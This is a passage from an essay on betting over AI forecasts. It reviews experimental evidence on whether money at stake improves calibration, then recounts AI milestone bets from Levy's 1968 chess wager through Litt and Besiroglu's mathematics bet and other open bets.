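- Several expected superintelligence to be a catastrophe, in which case the winnings would come too late to be of use.
- The Metaculus question might resolve years after the event, or the website might reword it or close, so that someone could be right about AI and still lose.
- One commenter asked why anybody worried about AI would put 10,000 dollars into a bet instead of giving it to a group working on the problem, and thought a bet with someone more prominent would be a better signal.

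Grilo answered the first objection by offering a later deadline. Suppose someone is 60% sure that superintelligence will arrive before it, and thinks there is an 80% chance that Grilo would then pay. On a stake of 10,000 dollars, their expected gain is (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4) × 10,000 = 800 dollars, but they have a 40% chance of losing the whole stake. Under the logarithmic rule, a person with 50,000 dollars in savings should decline the bet. For someone who thinks money would be nearly worthless after superintelligence, no reasonable deadline would help, and only payment in advance would make the bet attractive.

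Caplan takes the harshest view of people who never bet, arguing in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically* that they privately realise they don't understand their subject. Sumner is a good counterexample. Before the 2024 US election, he publicly gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, when he recalls the betting markets being at 60% to 65%. At a price of 62.5%, his expected profit would have been about $200 per $1,000 staked, but he didn't bet. He didn't want the trouble of opening an account for a small bet. He would have wanted to consult his wife about a large one, and she would have been unhappy if he lost thousands of dollars on politics. He also feared that if he accepted one challenge, hostile readers would keep sending him more.

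A refusal to bet is stronger evidence about a forecaster's beliefs when the critic offering the bet has removed the ordinary reasons to refuse. If the forecaster can choose the odds, the stake, the deadline and the person who holds the money, and still won't bet on a claim they call nearly certain, then delay, risk and mistrust no longer explain the refusal well. The forecaster may still dislike betting, so it helps to know whether they bet on other things.

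Grilo has turned down a bet himself. A commenter who found $10,000 too small to bother with proposed that Grilo pay $50,000 at once and get $75,000 back if AI could not do the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. At the commenter's interest rate of 4.5%, the bet would be worth taking only if Grilo put the chance of such automation below about 15%. He declined because $50,000 was a large part of his savings and he too expected AI to automate most software engineering by then. He doubted that this would lead to an explosion in economic growth, but the bet was not about growth. Someone who knew only that he had refused might have wrongly concluded that he had lost confidence in his scepticism.

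## Does money at stake make people better calibrated?

Someone can bet money on a belief and still be wrong. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people judge their own knowledge more accurately when money is at stake. Many of their experiments use trivia questions, because a participant can answer dozens in an hour and the experimenter can check the answers immediately.

### Certain, wrong and willing to bet

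In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people factual questions and had them state the odds that each answer was right. The participants were consistently overconfident. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, only about three quarters of their answers were right.

To test whether people meant these odds, the experimenters offered them a game. It covered every answer to which a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. For each of these answers, the experimenters would draw a poker chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones. The participant would pay a dollar for every wrong answer and receive a dollar for every red chip. The chance of drawing a red chip is 2 in 102, so people who care only about the money should play if they expect fewer than about 2% of these answers to be wrong.

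Many participants were willing to play, although the game was a bad one for them. Someone who had given twenty such answers and got a quarter of them wrong would pay 5 dollars and receive 39 cents on average, for a loss of about 4.60 dollars.

Some participants may have agreed to play for fun, since the sums were small. But people who had exaggerated their odds, and privately expected a quarter of their answers to be wrong, would have seen that they were likely to lose. The participants' willingness to play is therefore good evidence that they believed the odds they gave, and their wrong answers show that they were badly calibrated.

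### Paying people before they answer

The participants in that game had already stated their odds, so it could not show whether the prospect of money would have made them more careful. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) provides some evidence. Heath and Tversky gave 55 students 30 four-choice questions and asked how confident they were in each answer. In the instructions, they explained calibration and warned that both overconfidence and underconfidence would reduce the students' earnings in a later game. Psychology students took part for course credit, and economics students played for cash.

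The paid students took longer and got 47% of the answers right, versus 43% for the unpaid students. But their average confidence was also higher, at 60% versus 53%, so they were overconfident by 13 percentage points and the unpaid students by 10. This is only weak evidence that money makes calibration worse, because the economics students may have differed from the psychology students in other ways, but it gives no sign that money makes calibration better.

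In another of their experiments, Heath and Tversky used the Brier score to reward honest probabilities. They chose 23 students who thought they knew a lot about either politics or football and little about the other. Each student predicted 20 football games and the winner of 20 state contests in the 1988 presidential election. For the predictions later turned into bets, the students' stated probabilities implied that they would be right 69% of the time. They were right 64% of the time in their weak subject and 60% in their strong one. So they were overconfident even though the payment rule penalised overconfidence, and more so in the subject they thought they knew.

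People can also be well calibrated without any money at stake. In *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, Goodie and Young (2007) asked 185 students which of two randomly chosen American states had more people. The students, who played only for points, were 75.9% confident on average and right 75.1% of the time. This slightly overstates how well calibrated they were, because the experimenters had excluded seven people for signs of inattention, including extreme overconfidence or underconfidence. Averages can also hide overconfidence on some answers that cancels underconfidence on others. Even so, the gap between confidence and accuracy was far smaller than among Heath and Tversky's paid students.

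The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. The psychologist Gigerenzer and his co-authors proposed a theory of when overconfidence appears, disappears or turns into underconfidence. They argue that people use clues that usually work, such as assuming that a state with several famous cities has a large population. People will look overconfident if an experimenter picks questions on which such clues fail. Choosing pairs of states at random avoids this problem. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 studies that used selected questions with 35 that used representative ones. They found less overconfidence in the representative studies, even after allowing for how hard the questions were.

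### Underconfident with fifty francs at stake

The strongest evidence against general overconfidence in bets comes from an experiment in Zurich. Blavatskyy (2008), in *Betting on own knowledge*, gave 48 students ten trivia questions and then let each choose how to play for 50 Swiss francs, then worth about 39 dollars:

- The student wins if one of their ten answers, picked at random, is right.
- The student wins a lottery whose chance equals the share of questions they answered correctly. They see the chance but don't know that it comes from their score.
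- Chance decides which of these two games the student plays.

Someone with six right answers has a 60% chance of winning whether they bet on their answers or take the lottery. They should prefer the bet if they think they got more than six right, prefer the lottery if they think they got fewer, and be indifferent only if they correctly think they got six. Of the 48 students, 31 chose the lottery, 14 bet on their answers and 3 left it to chance, so most appeared underconfident.

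But the experiment had no unpaid group, so it can't show that money made anyone less confident. It also shows only the direction of each error, so a student who was off by half a question counts the same as one who was off by five.

Some students may also have preferred the lottery for reasons other than their beliefs. Blavatskyy measured their attitudes to risk and to unknown odds, and neither explained their choices. However, Heath and Tversky found that people who feel unsure of an answer would rather play a lottery with the same chance of winning. That could explain why students with five or fewer right answers mostly chose the lottery, but not why most of those with eight or nine did too, so some of the underconfidence is probably real. Other researchers who used bets to measure confidence also found general underconfidence, which was smaller but still present after they corrected for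 attitudes to risk.

Blavatskyy also describes an experiment by Cesarini and colleagues, who asked people for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. Overconfidence fell by about 65% when the researchers introduced payments and asked people how many of their ten ranges contained the answer, instead of asking for a probability. Because both changes came together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money. One student exploited the payments by giving enormous ranges for nine questions and a single number for the tenth. This made it almost certain that nine of his ten ranges would be correct, so he appeared perfectly calibrated while revealing almost nothing about what he knew.

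A well-known argument for making experts bet relies on a study by Hoelzl and Rustichini. Its participants went from overconfident to underconfident when the task became less familiar, and the change was larger when they played for money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that political experts stayed nearly as confident in their judgement after their predictions failed. The essay *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* applies Hoelzl and Rustichini's result to his research and argues that he should have made the experts bet. But Hoelzl and Rustichini measured whether people thought they would do better than others. A person can be right about beating most rivals and still give badly calibrated probabilities, so the study only weakly supports the idea that betting would have improved the experts' forecasts.

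### A taste for betting on oneself

In another set of experiments, Heath and Tversky tested which bets people prefer when the chances of winning are equal. After students answered trivia questions and stated their confidence, they could bet on an answer or on a lottery whose chance of winning matched that confidence. A student who was 75% sure could bet on being right or on drawing a winning chip from a bag in which 75 of 100 chips were winners. If only the chance of winning mattered, the students should have had no preference.

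| Confidence in the answer | Paid students who bet on their answer | Unpaid students who bet on their answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% to 100% | 55% | 69% |

Students tended to bet on their answers when they felt sure and on the lottery when they didn't. When Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with a lottery whose chance of winning was six percentage points higher than the student's confidence, students still bet on their answers in 70% of the choices on high-confidence questions.

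The students who knew about either politics or football also preferred bets on their strong subject to equally likely lotteries, and preferred the lotteries to bets on their weak subject. Because they were most overconfident in their strong subject, this preference cost them about 15% of their expected earnings.

Heath and Tversky explain this by the credit and blame that come with a bet. Football experts can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset, while novices seem merely lucky when they win and ignorant when they lose. A bet can therefore be worth more to an expert than its expected payout, even if nobody else is watching.

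Goodie and Young suggest instead that people like to bet on anything they could get better at, even if they aren't good at it yet. In their experiments, one group bet on its own answers and another bet on what looked like random numbers. Someone who was 75% confident and took the bet would win 100 points or lose 300, the same three-to-one terms as Litt's bet on AI papers. The "random" results secretly depended on whether the person's earlier answers had been right, so both groups faced the same chances. In the first set of experiments, people accepted 75.8% of the bets on their answers and 55.5% of the bets on apparently random events. In the later experiment, with 185 students, the figures were 71.9% and 45.6%.

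Those students were well calibrated on average, so overconfidence can't explain why they preferred to bet on their answers. The preference may depend on both skill and the chance to improve. In *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments that separated how competent people felt from their dislike of unknown odds, and found that each independently affected their choices.

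This preference also distorts attempts to measure beliefs. In *Belief elicitation when more than money matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2019) tested a standard method in which people state their chance of success and then either bet on themselves or play a lottery, whichever has the better chance of winning based on the chance they stated. People who care only about money do best by answering honestly, but those who enjoy betting on themselves will report a higher chance so that they can bet on themselves more often. Reported beliefs were 7% higher than under a method designed to reduce this effect. In a later version of the paper, Benoît and colleagues add that people like betting that they will do well and dislike betting that they will do badly.

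### Reading an expert's bet

An AI researcher who bets on a milestone in their own field may be paying partly for the pleasure of backing their own judgement. The bet's break-even probability then overstates how likely they think they are to win. For example, a researcher who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will miss a milestone might bet on a miss at odds that require a 75% chance to break even.

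Heath and Tversky's last experiment suggests that people without expertise create a larger problem. They asked 68 students how much they valued a ticket that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some statements were about familiar subjects, such as housing at the students' own university, and others were about unfamiliar ones, such as housing at a university in Las Vegas. Different students priced tickets on opposite statements, for example that more than 70% of the Las Vegas undergraduates lived on campus, or that fewer than 70% did. Since one of the two must be true, the prices for the pair should average $7.50 if people care only about expected money.

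| Bet | Average price |
|---|---|
| Familiar subject | $7.12 |
| Coin toss | $7.00 |
| Unfamiliar subject | $5.96 |

Students paid nearly 20% more to bet on familiar subjects than on unfamiliar ones, but hardly more than they paid to bet on a coin toss. Most of the difference was therefore a discount on unfamiliar subjects. Students paid 5.96 dollars, averaged across both sides of the bet, for a ticket that paid 15 dollars if it won. These prices can't be taken directly as beliefs, because they would imply probabilities averaging about 40%, and the probabilities of two opposite outcomes must average 50%.

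Suppose a lawyer who knows little about AI would pay at most 40 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 if an AI system proves a famous theorem by 2030. He would also pay at most 40 for a ticket that pays 100 if no AI system does. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and his low prices reflect a dislike of betting on AI rather than doubt that the proof will happen.

Heath and Tversky concluded that it may be impossible to infer people's beliefs from their choices between bets. That seems too pessimistic for a bet on an AI milestone, where an onlooker needs only a rough estimate. If an expert takes a bet that breaks even at a probability of 75%, that is weak evidence against the expert believing the probability is 70%, but much stronger evidence against the expert believing it is 30%.

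### When money moves confidence

Money can also change how sure people feel. Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that people become more confident when they might gain money and less confident when they might lose it, even though a 10 dollar reward for success and a 10 dollar fine for failure give the same reason to take care. The preprint *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* describes four further experiments on judgements about things people saw, in which payments for accurate probabilities consistently biased the answers.

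Some of this bias seems to come from having made a choice. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, found a smaller bias when people judged something they had not chosen. Someone who makes a public prediction about AI and then bets on it has made a choice, so the larger bias may apply to them.

In memory experiments where people predicted which items they would later recall, paying them for accurate predictions also made them much more overconfident. Any improvement in telling memorable items from forgettable ones was too small to offset the added overconfidence.

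### Insincere answers or careless ones?

Payments have had a clearer effect on answers to political surveys, where people may have a reason to misstate their beliefs. Supporters of different parties often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In 2015 the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. The gap shrank further when they also paid people for admitting they didn't know. That year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna also found that paying for accuracy reduced partisan bias in answers about the economy.

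Bullock and colleagues explain this as partisan cheerleading, in which people give the answer that makes their party look good even though they don't believe it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that unemployment fell under a president she dislikes, but she gets 20 cents' worth of pleasure from saying it rose. If a correct answer pays one dollar, saying it fell is worth 70 cents to her on average and saying it rose is worth 50 cents (30 cents in expected payment plus 20 in pleasure), so she answers honestly. If she were only 55% sure that it fell, the two answers would be worth 55 and 65 cents, and she would still say it rose. The gap that remains after payment may therefore include some insincere answers.

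The other explanation is that money makes people think. Someone might blame the president without reflection, then, when offered a dollar, remember that a neighbour had found work that year. Prior and colleagues allow for both explanations, arguing that partisans give the convenient answer even when they know better or could have worked it out. The effect of paying for "don't know" answers suggests that many people had claimed to know more than they did, but it doesn't show whether they realised this before the researchers offered them money.

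Measuring response times and including nonpolitical questions could separate the explanations. If money makes people think more carefully, they should take longer and also answer the nonpolitical questions better. People who were only cheering for their side can switch to the honest answer immediately.

People also make predictions about AI to express support or opposition. A critic who says language models will never do original mathematics, or an executive who says they will replace all programmers next year, may be doing this and might give a more moderate probability if money were at stake. If so, the money makes the stated forecast more sincere, but the underlying belief could still be badly calibrated.

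### A month's income for the right answer

Most laboratory payments are small, so perhaps people would reason better if more were at stake. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They compared no payment, a normal laboratory payment, and one a hundred times larger, worth more than a month's income. The students worked on four kinds of problem that people often get wrong:

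- using the overall frequency of an event when judging a particular case
- ignoring an irrelevant number when making an estimate
- working out what follows from a condition that may not hold
- answering riddles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

The students spent about 40% longer on the problems when the payment was very high, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The largest gains came from relying less on first intuitions. Even a payment worth a month's income did not come close to removing any of the four errors. More time doesn't help someone who doesn't know they are using the wrong method.

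Markets could still produce accurate prices if people who make mistakes bet less than people who don't. Enke, Graeber and Oprea studied this in *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate* (2022), using betting markets, auctions and committees with 15 well-known reasoning problems. This works only if the people who are right are also more confident. Suppose seven traders confidently make the same mistake and stake 20 dollars each, while three traders have the right answer but feel unsure and stake 5 each. The wrong answer then attracts 140 dollars and the right one 15, so letting people choose their stakes makes the market less accurate than a simple vote.

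### Real money, play money and polls

The most direct comparison of real and pretend stakes comes from American football. Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared prices for 208 professional games in the 2003 season on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The favourites in both markets won about two thirds of the games, and the markets did not differ significantly in accuracy. Both also did better than almost all of the nearly 2,000 entrants in a football forecasting contest.

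A sample of 208 games could miss a small advantage for either market, but real money clearly wasn't necessary for accurate prices. Traders on NewsFutures still had reasons to be accurate, because they could win prizes and enjoy a high ranking. Play money may even have an advantage, because people in a play-money market mostly get rich by predicting well, so the traders with the most influence tend to have good records. In a real-money market, a trader with a large sum to bet may have inherited it.

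Pavel Atanasov and colleagues later compared markets with polls that scored each person's probabilities. Over two years, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one of the two methods and had them forecast 261 political and economic events around the world. Traders competed for rankings based on play-money earnings, and poll forecasters for rankings based on Brier scores. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and corrected the average for its past errors.

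That last correction deals with calibration directly. If events that a crowd calls 70% likely have happened 80% of the time, one can move its next 70% forecast nearer to 80%. This requires a record of earlier forecasts, regardless of how much the forecasters had at stake. The Metaculus forecasters Prieto studied competed for prize money, and about 30% of their forecasts still did worse than a completely flat one.

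### From trivia to forecasts years ahead

People were also overconfident about Heath and Tversky's football and election questions, which resolved within five weeks, so overconfidence isn't confined to trivia. But many bets on AI are about events several years away, and none of these experiments asked people to bet on events that distant.

The evidence that money makes people more sincere probably applies best to AI forecasts, because the effect depends on what people gain by misstating their beliefs. A dollar can outweigh the pleasure of praising one's party in an anonymous survey, but no experiment here offered enough to outweigh what an AI executive can gain from a bold forecast.

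People may also accept bets on AI more readily than bets on facts that somebody already knows. Heath and Tversky asked 184 people to choose between guessing whether a random share price would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. A correct guess paid 5 dollars either way. Two thirds preferred to guess about tomorrow, although they knew equally little about both days. They may have found it less embarrassing to be ignorant of something that nobody could know yet. A bet about AI in 2030 may therefore take less conviction than a bet on a trivia answer.

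Money reliably makes people spend more time on a question, and the extra time could help forecasters more than it helped the students in Nairobi. Students in a laboratory can only think about what they already know, but someone with a large bet on an AI milestone can test the latest models, read the resolution criteria carefully and ask researchers what is holding back progress. The experiments don't show how much this kind of effort improves a forecast.

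There is little sign that money alone improves calibration, and in some experiments it increased overconfidence. The trivia results may be too optimistic a guide to AI forecasts, because people tend to bet on disputed milestones, where the usual clues are least reliable, and wait years to learn the result. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players show little or no overconfidence, probably because they repeatedly find out whether they were right. Someone who bets in 2026 on a milestone for 2031 gets one result in five years, however much money is at stake.

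## What have bets on AI milestones shown?

People have bet on AI milestones since at least 1968. Usually one side is a sceptic who thinks machines won't manage something by a certain date. Sceptics won the best-known early bets, on chess and Go. Since 2022 they have mostly lost, and some have conceded years before the deadline.

### Chess and Go

In August 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie 500 pounds that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. The bet was at even odds, so Levy could expect to profit only if the chance of a machine victory was below 50%. He later recalled that he was earning 895 pounds a year, so he was risking a far larger share of his income than most people who have bet on AI since.

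David Levy settled the bet in Toronto in 1978 by playing Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of its time. He drew the first game, lost the fourth and won the match 3.5 to 1.5.

While the bet was still running, Levy wrote that he would win even if it were extended by ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He was about right on the extension, since the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, but wrong about the world champion, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. His win in 1978 did little to show onlookers which forecast was better.

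The Go bet came much closer to having the opposite result. In 1997 John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur Go player, bet the programmer Darren Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him by the end of 2010. Tromp played Many Faces of Go in the last days of 2010 and won 4–0. In January 2012 he lost a rematch against another program, Zen, 3–1. If the deadline had been the end of 2012, Tromp would probably have lost the bet, even with the same beliefs and the same history of Go programs.

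### Losing with years to spare

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often, bet AI researcher Matthew Barnett 500 dollars at even odds that no AI system would earn an A on five of six of Caplan's economics exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of them. Less than three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan wrote that he expected to lose.

One A does not settle a bet on six exams, so Caplan's remark was a forecast, though a reasonable one. If a model has an 80% chance of an A on each exam, independently, it has about a 66% chance of getting As on at least five of the six. Developers also had nearly six years left to release better models.

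In 2022 Barnett and another AI researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, publicly offered to bet against people who expected extremely powerful AI within a few years, with a list of milestones to settle the bet. They conceded in 2023. By then Barnett had already bet on AI progress against Caplan, and Besiroglu did the same two years later against the mathematician Daniel Litt. A "sceptic" in these bets is only someone who doubts that AI will reach a particular milestone by a particular date, and the same person can take the other side of the next one.

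### Litt against Besiroglu

The bet between Litt and Besiroglu is unusually well documented, because both men explained their terms in public and Litt later explained why he had been wrong. It grew out of a thread that Litt started on X on 9 March 2025 to make fun of inflated predictions about AI. In it, he warned readers that AI would smell flowers for them and then "be the flower too", according to *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Be Giant's interview with him.

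In the discussion that followed, Besiroglu proposed a bet, staking 250 dollars against Litt's 750 that by 2030 AI models would autonomously write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. At those stakes, Besiroglu would break even on average if the chance of success were 25%. Litt added that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by then, but was quite unlikely to produce one on its own.

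Neither man seems to have been hedging. Litt stood to lose money if machines were taking over part of his profession. Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models, so he would win the bet when his business was probably doing well. To hedge, each would have taken the other's side. Litt did see a consolation, telling Be Giant that his losing was probably better for science.

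Several versions of the terms are in circulation, and they describe different events.

| Version | Field | Standard | How many papers | Cost limit | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu's market page, 2025 | Number theory | *Annals* papers of 2025 | Repeatable | $100,000 of computing per paper | March 2030 |
| Litt's essay, February 2026 | Not specified | "Best few papers" of 2025 | Several | Comparable to human experts | 2030 |
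| Litt's interview, August 2026 | Number theory | *Annals* papers of 2025 | Several | Not mentioned | 2030 |
| The interviewer's summary | Mathematics | Good enough for *Annals* | One | Not mentioned | 2030 |

The most detailed version of the bet is *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), a play-money market on Manifold. The models must do new research, not just imitate the look of a paper, and may not receive detailed mathematical guidance. Litt decides whether they have succeeded. He wrote in the comments that $100,000 was a rough estimate of what a top mathematician's *Annals* paper costs. He saw the bet as a stand-in for the larger question of whether the best models would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research. He therefore expected the models to produce more than one such paper, although a single autonomous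 proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis would also count.

These details changed people's forecasts considerably. One trader put the probability above 70% if the bet required AI to be competitive with human mathematicians by 2030, but below 35% if it required AI to be dominant.

Another commenter calculated what the repeatable version would imply. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at 100,000 dollars each, a company could match its yearly output for 4 million dollars. For 400 million dollars it could produce a hundred times as much, which the commenter guessed was worth more than all the mathematics people do in a year. On this reading, Besiroglu would win only if runaway technological change was already under way. Someone could reasonably doubt that would happen and still expect AI to write one *Annals* paper.

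It was also hard to establish what a model had done alone. One commenter put the chance below 10% but was still wary of betting, because a company with billions of dollars at stake might claim an autonomous result when people had secretly guided the work.

Litt was both a party to the bet and its judge. To address this conflict of interest, he said in advance that he meant to give Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear, for example if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others.

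The traders thought Besiroglu had got a bargain. The price on Besiroglu's market was 63% in October 2025, and although Besiroglu's market had slipped to 56% by December, it was back at 63% in April 2026. If 63% was right, his 250-dollar stake had an expected profit of

0.63 × 750 − 0.37 × 250 = 380 dollars

The April price is strangely low, given that Litt, who would decide the result, had announced two months earlier that he expected to lose. Some traders may not have heard, and others may have been unwilling to tie up their points until 2030.

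### Why Litt conceded

Litt changed his mind over about a year. In July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he called the progress amazing but warned against reading too much into it. In a passage that Willison (2025) reprinted, he pointed out that olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He thought AI still had trouble with long-term planning, consistency and tasks with no clear reward, though he allowed that developers might soon solve these problems or might already have.

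By February 2026 he expected to lose. In the essay that Marginal Revolution quotes, he wrote that the tone of his earlier comments had been more mistaken than their content, which was mostly cautious. He still doubted that models were as original as the very best mathematicians. He questioned whether one could invent an important new concept or ask the right question, but no longer thought a lack of originality would keep him from losing the bet.

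On 1 August OpenAI published ten results by its model Astra. Each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Litt responded, "It's a big deal", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. He conceded within about a week, 17 months into a 60-month bet.

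The *Annals* had not accepted an AI-written paper, and Litt told Be Giant that the bet's condition had not yet been met. He expected it to be met very soon.

Litt said he had made two mistakes, one of them about the speed of progress. In 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person, but they weren't doing the excellent research that a person with that much knowledge would have done, so he concluded that they lacked some other ability. Developers supplied the missing abilities more easily than he expected. Some turned out to be unnecessary, because the models could use their superhuman strengths to compensate for not having them.

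He had also wrongly imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models did excellent work on what he called "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. This was very close to the unclear case he had described when he set the terms, so conceding was consistent with his promise to settle such cases in Besiroglu's favour.

The concession also shows how sure he had become. Call *q* the probability that Litt gave to losing. If he had let the bet run, his expected loss would have been

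750*q* − 250(1 − *q*) = 1,000*q* − 250

Conceding cost him 750 dollars for certain, which is 1,000(1 − *q*) more than he would have lost on average by waiting. If he was 95% sure of losing, he gave up 50 dollars on average by conceding, and if he was only 80% sure, he gave up 200. He also gave up the use of the money for three and a half years. A person who cared only about money would never concede early, so Litt must have valued something else, such as a reputation for admitting mistakes. But conceding for that reason would have been expensive if he had still thought he had a good chance of winning.

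A concession is a statement of belief, so anyone who scores Litt's original forecast should wait to see whether models meet the condition. Scoring it earlier would mean using his 2026 forecast to judge his 2025 forecast.

Later events have largely met it. In October OpenAI released more than 700 papers, including some on number theory. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a human would have earned an instant Fields Medal for a result related to the Riemann hypothesis. If he is right, the work is clearly good enough, but it may have cost too much. Besiroglu's version allows 100,000 dollars per paper, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for the Millennium Prize Problems, so whether the work qualifies could depend on how one divides that cost among the results.

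The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the bet less well, although Litt had named that problem as one that could settle the bet by itself. He required the AI to work autonomously, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge directed Claude towards a promising approach. Choosing the approach would ordinarily count as detailed mathematical guidance, so the proof would fail Besiroglu's terms. Many people who remember the bet as "AI will write an *Annals* paper" would still probably say that the proof had settled it.

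### The Riemann bet

Litt's other lost bet had simpler terms. On 21 December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet him $200 at even odds that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026. As Zvi describes the bet, the proof did not have to come from an AI. A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, also had a draft proof of more than 900 pages, though he said it still had problems.

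Litt had good reason to take the bet, since almost everybody else thought a proof that soon was very unlikely. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is just one of those problems, so the chance of a proof by then could be no higher. Even at 10%, Schwartz's expected loss on his $200 bet would have been $160, and Litt's expected gain would have been the same.

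Zvi adds that a bet at those odds should have been very easy to hedge. Suppose a prediction market had sold tickets on a proof by the end of 2026 for 5 cents per dollar of payout (an invented price). Litt could have spent 20 dollars on tickets that would pay 400 dollars if a proof was found by then.

| | Proof by end of 2026 | No proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with Schwartz | −$200 | +$200 |
| Cost of tickets | −$20 | −$20 |
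| Payout on tickets | +$400 | $0 |
| Result | +$180 | +$180 |

He would have made 180 dollars either way. So he accepted very good terms if the market price was anywhere near that low, even though he lost. We can't tell from one win whether Schwartz understood something about AI that other people missed or took a bad bet for fun and got lucky.

### How much should one result count?

Because a bet has a winner and a loser, its result seems like stronger evidence than it is. Onlookers can best judge how much one result should change their beliefs when two people have published their probabilities, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did for an AI winning an olympiad gold medal.

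Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records the terms of a bet on whether an AI system built before the olympiad could win gold under contest conditions, including the time limits, in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Suppose an onlooker trusted the two men equally beforehand, and take their figures as exactly 8% and 16%. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's forecast move from 1:1 to

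0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, or 2:1

When Christiano set out the bet, he wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if he won. A bit corresponds to a factor of two in the odds. Yudkowsky won, so an onlooker who started out 50% confident in his forecast over Christiano's should now be 67% confident.

If no AI system had won gold, the onlooker would have learned much less. Christiano had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky 84%, so the odds would have moved in Christiano's favour by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. When two people think an event is unlikely, the one who thinks it less likely can gain only a little credit if it doesn't happen.

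Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought the medal was unlikely. Yudkowsky won the bet although he gave the medal only a 16% chance, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.71. Christiano's score was 0.85. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received.

An onlooker who started at even odds would need five results like this one in a row to reach 20:1, since four give 16:1 and five give 32:1. The results would also have to be independent, and several mathematics milestones in the same year are not. The two men's underlying disagreement was about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps. The medal is weaker evidence on that question, because someone who expected gradual progress could also have given it a 16% chance.

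Most bets don't allow this calculation, because the bettors never publish their probabilities. Litt's bet with Besiroglu showed only that Litt put the chance below 25% and Besiroglu put it above. A clear success by 2030 would favour Besiroglu's estimate by 1.5 to one if Litt had thought the chance was 20% and Besiroglu 30%, and by 16 to one if they had thought it was 5% and 80%, but 750 dollars would change hands in either case.

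### Bets that are still open

The oldest open bet of this kind began in 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked 10,000 dollars through Long Bets, with the winnings going to charity. In the test, a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and with people, and tries to identify the machine.

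Their rules make the test much harder than its usual form. Three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must do about as well as the people when the judges rank how human each one seems. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes. A judge with two hours can ask for a childhood story and return to it an hour later to check the details.

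Gary Marcus, the critic of the AI industry whose challenge to Elon Musk went unanswered, made a similar bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include the coding and proof-checking ones from the challenge to Musk, as well as producing a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

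Brundage needs eight tasks to win, so those last three are enough to decide the bet. If AI systems did everything else on the list but fell short of the highest prizes in literature, film and science, the score would be seven and Marcus would win. Someone who knew only that the sceptic had won would then have a poor idea of what AI could do in 2027.

### Why the known bets are not a fair sample

The table lists the accepted bets that have ended or in which one side has said it expects to lose. It excludes bets about the end of the world, because they concern an outcome rather than a particular ability.

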